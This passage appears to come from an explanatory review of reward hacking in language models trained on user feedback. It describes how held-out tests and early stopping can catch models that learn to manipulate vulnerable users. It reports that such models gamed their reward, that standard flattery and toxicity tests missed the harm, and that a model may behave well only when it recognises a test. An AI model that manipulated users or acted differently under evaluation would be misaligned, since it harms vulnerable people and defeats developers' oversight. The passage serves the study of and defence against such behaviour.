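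A withheld test should be unfamiliar to the model and also resemble the conversations in which harm occurs. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxicity on their manipulative models, but these tests didn't resemble the harmful conversations, and the scores were often no worse than before training. Adding safety data to the training improved some scores without removing the manipulation. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a sample of about 150 lowers that chance to 5%. Testers therefore need to seek out vulnerable users' conversations. A reward-seeking model may also recognise a new test and behave well for the new grader.

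Developers can also stop training before the model has fully exploited the reward. Jiang and colleagues stopped when many turns failed their checks, when exploitation became severe, or when the model's choice of words kept becoming more random. Stopping early limits the damage only if developers notice the problem in time. Williams and colleagues' models became harmful within a few rounds while their reward kept rising. Developers therefore need a check other than the reward to decide when to stop, such as having people read conversations with the users who are easiest to influence.
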